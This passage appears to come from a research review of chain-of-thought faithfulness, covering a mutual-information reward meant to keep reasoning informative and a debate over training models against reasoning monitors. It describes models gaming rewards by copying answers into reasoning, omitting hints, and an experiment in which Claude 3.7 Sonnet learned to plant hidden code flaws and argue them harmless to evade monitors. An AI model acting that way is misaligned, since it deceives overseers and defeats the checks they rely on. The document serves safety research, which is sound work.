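An obvious way a model could game recovery training is by copying its answer into its reasoning. After the training, 34.7% of the programming model's chains of thought contained a copy of its program. But when Anwar and colleagues deleted the copies, the monitor still caught 35.6% of the cheats, compared with 37.4% with the copies in place. Copying alone also raised the reward only slightly. On 50 science questions, replacing the reasoning with the answer raised the reward by less than 3%, and adding the answer to the reasoning raised it by about 5%.

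In the February 2026 paper that introduced the reward, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B how it could game the measure. With one prompt, the share of texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, though a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of texts. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the average score hardly changed, but it was 26% higher with that prompt, which doesn't seem negligible. The model was also reacting to a description of the reward, and a more capable model might work out how to game it without one.

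Better evidence comes from measures that the reward doesn't include. Monitors became more accurate, although the recovery training didn't use them. A judge also found that the programming model's code followed the plan in its reasoning 78.6% of the time after training, up from 6.8%. Yu and colleagues' measure of the causal importance of reasoning rose about sixfold in the same model. This measure is less independent of the reward, since both depend on how much the text changes the probability of the output. Causal importance didn't rise on the harmful requests.

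The reward doesn't address one of the most familiar failures, leaving out a hint. Suppose a prompt suggests that the answer is B, and the model argues for B in all eight of its chains of thought without mentioning the suggestion. All eight predict B equally well, so each gets a reward of about zero, and mentioning the hint would not raise it. Because the reward compares chains of thought written for the same prompt, it can't detect an influence that affects them all equally. It therefore makes the reasoning more informative about the output but not about what caused the reasoning.

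Nobody has yet shown how long the repair lasts. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must test whether the gains survive more training and attempts at evasion, especially as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

### What does informative reasoning cost?

Sullivan and Koller argue that limiting language drift limits reward, but this doesn't directly imply that getting informative reasoning with Anwar and colleagues' method would worsen performance. Sullivan and Koller's theorem is about limiting a model's distance from human language, whereas the method limits changes in what follows a given text. They also think a model can probably do some tasks acceptably well with very little drift.

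The measured losses in accuracy have been modest so far. On the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, training with the new objective changed accuracy by −0.8 points on GPQA-Diamond, +0.4 on MMLU-Pro and +2.9 on AIME. The compressed model became more accurate on all three tests, though it reached only 64.2% on AIME, compared with 77.9% before compression. The difference was larger in the February stress test, where the model trained on the mutual-information reward scored 81.6% with an ordinary prompt, about 10 points below a model trained on the task reward alone. That gap disappeared when the prompt described the reward, so it may reflect differences between runs.

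These experiments adjusted the reasoning of a model that already had its skills. They can't show whether reinforcement learning on new and harder problems is slower when the reasoning has to stay informative, which a frontier developer would also want to know.

### Should developers train against monitors?

Rewarding information is different from penalising what a monitor finds. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether developers should ever train with such penalties. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects arguments from both sides and tentatively favours some use of them.

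Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this when they train on outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it when they train on a model's internals. How much harm each training signal does is an empirical question. On this view, developers who train only on outputs may give up the best way to correct a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

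Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends on what the monitor can see. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by changing only what it wrote in its reasoning. Josh Levy suggests that if the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert hidden flaws in code while evading monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and it learned to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When it faced both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it succeed.

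Bronson Schoen replies to Nanda that the priority is having a detector that training hasn't affected. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the reasoning, but if they also train on the reasoning, and then on the internals, they may have nothing left to check against. Schoen also objects that, in practice, companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise.

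Matt MacDermott's example shows how much less useful a detector becomes when developers train models to pass it. Suppose 90% of a developer's training methods produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the test is easy to fool, nearly all of them pass and still only 10% are aligned.

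This argument is strongest for monitors that read reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* defends some training on internal probes, provided developers keep other measures for checking the result, but is more cautious about chains of thought. After training against one probe, a developer can fit new ones to other layers or data, but if training moves a calculation out of the text, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. People also rely directly on written reasoning, whereas they could never read raw activations.

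Some uses of a monitor fall between these positions. Kaufmann and colleagues' framework would allow rewards on the reasoning that don't conflict with the task, such as a reward for clear language. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, the post introducing the framework, expresses hope that it could become the basis of an industry-wide approach. A developer who catches a model cheating could also fix the faulty task, or train the model on a general principle that the cheating violated, instead of penalising the reasoning that revealed the cheating.

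The mutual-information objective breaks thezvi's rule but largely meets Schoen's condition, since the monitors stayed out of the reward. That isn't quite enough, because a developer would still have to choose the budget ε, the number of training steps and the version of the model to release. If they tried many settings and kept whichever gave the best monitor scores, they would be selecting for models that score well, including any that had learned to fool the monitors.
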